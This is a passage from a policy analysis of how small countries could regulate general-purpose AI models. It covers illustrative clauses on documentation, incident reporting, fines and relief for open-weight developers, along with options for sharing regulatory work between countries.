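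When a company delays a product, governments can't easily tell whether it is making a threat or being cautious. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that many European policymakers suspected companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies said they were being cautious about several laws at once. Either way, companies have a better excuse for delay when a country's rules are unclear.

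A provider's own government can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available (Fortune, 2026), and the department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Weaker AI rules would not have spared any country the 18-day loss of access. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

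Open-weight models offer some protection against both kinds of withdrawal, because nobody can recall a copy that a local firm has already downloaded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's R1 put capable reasoning models beyond the control of any single American company. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece, and running the model would take more. A small firm might have to rent those chips abroad or use a smaller model.

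### How much can a small regulator do?

Even wealthy countries have been slow to set up AI regulators. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the authorities that would enforce the AI Act's rules on finished products. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reported that only seven of the 27 had done so a month later, and that Belgium, France, Germany and Italy were among those that missed the deadline. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) found only eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026.

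That list records notifications, so a missing country may already have had officials at work. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, reports that member states were struggling with limited capacity and with national systems that differ in structure. National authorities in the EU do not have to supervise model providers, because the Commission does that, but a country outside the EU would need staff for both jobs.

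### Seven illustrative clauses

The clauses below suit a country with a few officials and a small market. Each clause adapts an existing law or bill, but the wording is original and no country has enacted it.

| Subject | Illustrative wording | What it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A general-purpose model is an AI model able to do many different tasks and to fit into many products. The ministry may set and revise indicators for recognising one. It may designate an especially capable or widely used model after hearing the provider. | The EU's definition, indicative threshold and power of designation |
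| Representative | A foreign provider with more than 200 business customers or 100,000 monthly users in the country must name a representative to answer the ministry and receive its orders. The representative may serve several countries. | Korea's rule for large foreign companies; the EU's authorised representative |
| Documentation | A provider must give the ministry its technical documentation within 30 days of a request. Documents prepared for the EU are acceptable if they are up to date and describe the model on offer here. The provider must add any test results it has in the national languages. | Article 53 of the EU's AI Act |
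| Information for downstream providers | A business that builds on a model may ask the provider about known limitations, relevant test results and planned changes. The provider must answer within 14 days, and may require confidentiality. No contract can remove this right. | The EU's Annex XII and Code of Practice; Vietnam's draft of October 2025 |
| Serious incidents | A provider must notify the ministry within 72 hours of learning that a serious incident involving its model has affected people or computer systems in the country, or probably will. Unauthorised access to computers counts even if nobody is hurt. A copy of a report to another government is enough. | New York's deadline; the EU Code's categories |
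| Penalties | The ministry must first order the provider to comply. If the provider ignores the order, the ministry may fine it up to 3 per cent of its turnover in the country, or 100,000 dollars if that is higher, and bar its model from new public contracts. | Korea's orders before fines; Brazil's use of local turnover |
| Relief | A provider with worldwide turnover below 10 million dollars, or one that publishes its model's weights under a free licence, can meet the duties on representatives, documentation and downstream information by publishing a short account of the model and its limitations. This relief does not cover designated models. | The EU's exemption for open-weight models |

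### The definition and the representative

If a small country fixed a compute threshold in a statute, its parliament might not return to the subject for years. University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes a similar problem in the EU, where the rules took years to negotiate and are difficult to change. A ministry could instead start with the EU's figure of 10^23 FLOP and revise it by decree. Providers would face little added burden beyond some uncertainty, and the ministry would need to review the figure every year or two.

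The clause could fail because nobody carries out the review. A government could also abuse it by designating a company because it had annoyed a minister. The provider's right to a hearing helps, but the provider should also be able to appeal to a court.

The representative gives the ministry somebody to write to. A large provider can easily afford one, but if 100 countries each required their own at 20,000 dollars a year, the total would be 2 million dollars a year. That would be a small expense for OpenAI but more than a start-up could afford. The user thresholds and the option of sharing a representative keep the total down.

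A company might name as its local representative a law firm that knows nothing about its models and holds none of its money. The clause would therefore need to treat a representative's breach as the company's own, as Korea does. Even then, the ministry would have an address but no assets to seize, so enforcement would still depend on the provider wanting to keep doing business in the country.

### Accepting documents written for Europe

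A country that recognises foreign paperwork might accept a document that a company wrote for the EU, accept the EU's judgement that the company complies, or exempt any company that the EU regulates. Under the illustrative clause, the country accepts only the document, so its ministry can still ask questions and reach its own view on compliance. If the EU later weakened its rules, the country could list the contents it requires and ask companies for any that are missing from the EU document.

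A provider that already has a file for the AI Office would need only a few hours to share it with the ministry, but would risk a leak. The written parts of the EU Code's form are short enough that one official could read them for ten models in a week and still have time for questions. The ministry must be able to keep the files secure. A provider would have good reason to refuse to share them if officials stored them in an ordinary email account.

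The country would also inherit the form's faults, including its lack of a field for test results, so the clause includes a separate request for results in the national languages. A provider might have none, and the clause does not require it to run the tests. Some providers, particularly Chinese companies that do not sell in the EU, may have no European file. They would have to write one or use the relief for open weights.

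### What a local firm could ask

The right to information would help the triage firm most. The firm could ask about missed chest pain and about any changes the provider plans to make before the firm's next round of tests. Many firms will ask the same questions, so the provider could answer them once on a page open to its customers. The ministry would have little to do until someone complained.

This clause requires more than EU law does, so a provider cannot comply just by reusing its EU documents. The provider would have to decide which test results are relevant, have lawyers check them, and give small customers information it may now share only with large ones. This clause is therefore the most likely of the seven to meet resistance. Like the EU's version, it could also fail without anyone noticing if the provider has run no tests or the firm is afraid to complain. A trade association could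 complain for its members without naming the firm.

### Hearing about an incident

The Hugging Face break-in showed how much governments depend on a provider to tell them which model was involved. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did. A small country would probably wait longer than the EU for such access.

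Sending a copy of an existing report takes the provider almost no work, and the 72-hour limit matches New York's. The ministry would need someone to receive reports at weekends and pass them to the people who handle cyberattacks or dangerous medical products, because a warning could otherwise go unread during an attack.

A provider may not know which countries an incident has affected, especially if its model has damaged software that people use everywhere. The words "or probably will" are meant to cover this, although companies could still read them narrowly. A duty to report every incident worldwide would be clearer, but it would overwhelm a small ministry with reports it could do nothing about.

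### Fines that a country can collect

The EU could impose a fine of 600 million dollars, or 3 per cent of turnover, on a provider with worldwide turnover of 20 billion. In a country where that provider earns 20 million a year, the same fine would equal 30 years of sales, and the provider would leave rather than pay. A fine of 3 per cent of local turnover would be 600,000 dollars, which the provider would want to avoid but would not leave the market over. The ministry's lawyers would have to spend time collecting it, and the provider may be able to delay payment for years.

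The clause sets a fixed minimum fine of 100,000 dollars because a free chatbot might have a million local users and almost no local sales. Excluding the provider from public contracts may work better than either fine, because the government doesn't need to collect anything, but it works badly if the government already depends on the model and has no alternative. The clause does not let the government cut off existing users, because a sudden ban could hurt hospitals more than the provider.

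### Relief for small and open developers

The clauses would apply in full to universities and to local firms that train models for their own languages, unless the law reduces their duties. They can publish a short account with little work, and the ministry can read it without having to request it.

However, many local firms will probably build on open-weight models because they are cheap and nobody can withdraw them. The relief therefore leaves the ministry with the least information about the models on which the country may depend most. The ministry could designate the one or two that local products use most, but it would have little leverage over a foreign developer that earned nothing in the country. It might be more useful for the ministry to test those models itself than to demand documents.

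### Three levels of ambition

A country can adopt the clauses in stages, or go beyond them.

| | Information only | Information and incident reports | Full regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Documentation for the ministry, answers for downstream providers | The same, plus notice of serious incidents | The same, plus safety frameworks, required tests and yearly outside audits |
| Closest existing rules | EU duties for all general-purpose models | Those duties plus reporting like New York's | EU duties for models with systemic risk, plus the Illinois audit |
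| Staff | A few officials and a lawyer | The same, plus someone on call and help from cyber specialists | Dozens of specialists; the EU has more than 40 in its AI safety unit |
| Main weakness | A provider that has not tested has little to disclose | A provider decides what it thinks is reportable | Cost, and the strongest reason for a provider to leave |

The full regime would cover some dangers that the others miss, because a provider could not avoid learning about a fault by declining to test for it. Much of the paperwork already exists. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks from American states, the EU and industry, and found that all nine included a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk reduction, but they differed on whether outside evaluation should be compulsory. A small country can read the published frameworks for free, but it would struggle to judge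 them or to find auditors to whom providers would give access.

For most countries, adding incident reports to the information duties seems to bring the most benefit for the effort. It takes few extra staff and covers events that the government would otherwise learn about from the news. A full national regime makes more sense for a country with a large market, or for several countries with small markets acting together.

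### Sharing the work

If ten countries each contributed four specialists to a regional office, it would have 40 people, about as many as the EU's AI safety unit. A provider would deal with one office and risk losing access to a larger market. The governments would have to agree on funding, secrecy and who decides when they disagree, which could easily take longer than passing ten separate laws.

Joint testing is a simpler place to start. Each country could write several hundred triage conversations in its own languages, and one laboratory could run them through the models' ordinary interfaces. The laboratory would not need special access from the providers, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever a model changed. Hacker and colleagues also recommend public testing tools, such as the open-source AI Verify, which developers can use to check their own products.

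National AI safety institutes have more expertise than most regulators. Hacker and colleagues put the planned budget of Britain's institute at 116 million euros, compared with 46.5 million for the EU's AI Office. Other countries could ask such institutes for their findings, but an institute that tests unreleased models under an agreement with a company may not be allowed to share the results.

The same paper describes international standards as the best way for deployer states to influence developers. Standards bodies usually give each country one vote, and the EU lets companies use certain standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. A coalition of small countries could try to add tests in more languages to a standard that providers already have to consider for Europe. It would need engineers who could spend years in meetings, and the large regulators would still have more influence.

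### The case for waiting

A country that passes no rules of its own will still benefit from foreign ones. When a provider runs one version of a model worldwide, a safeguard it adds for Europe also protects people elsewhere. Anyone can read the safety frameworks and training summaries that other countries require providers to publish. The EU can fine a large provider hundreds of millions of dollars, and a small ministry with three officials would add almost nothing to that pressure.

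The rules are also changing quickly. The EU has already amended its AI Act, and legislators in Korea and California have proposed changes to theirs. A country that copies one of these laws now may copy a mistake that legislators there are about to correct. There is hardly any evidence yet that disclosure duties have made a model safer, but there should be much more in two or three years.

Officials who read model documentation have less time to inspect hospitals, lenders and employers, over which they have real power. This is the practical side of the argument for regulating only how AI is used. A law that a ministry cannot enforce may even do harm, because foreign companies learn to ignore it while local firms must comply and bear the cost.

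These are good reasons not to build a full regime, but they are less convincing for problems that foreign regulators have no reason to solve. The EU's AI Office is unlikely to ask how well a model understands chest pain described in Khmer or Wolof. It receives files in confidence and has no general duty to share them with governments outside the EU. A medical triage firm that sells only in one of those countries probably cannot use the information rights in EU law either.

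A government that is unsure can use public contracts to request the information it needs now and see which providers agree. Its parliament could also pass the clauses on incidents and downstream information, with a review after three years, and postpone compulsory testing until other countries have shown whether it works.
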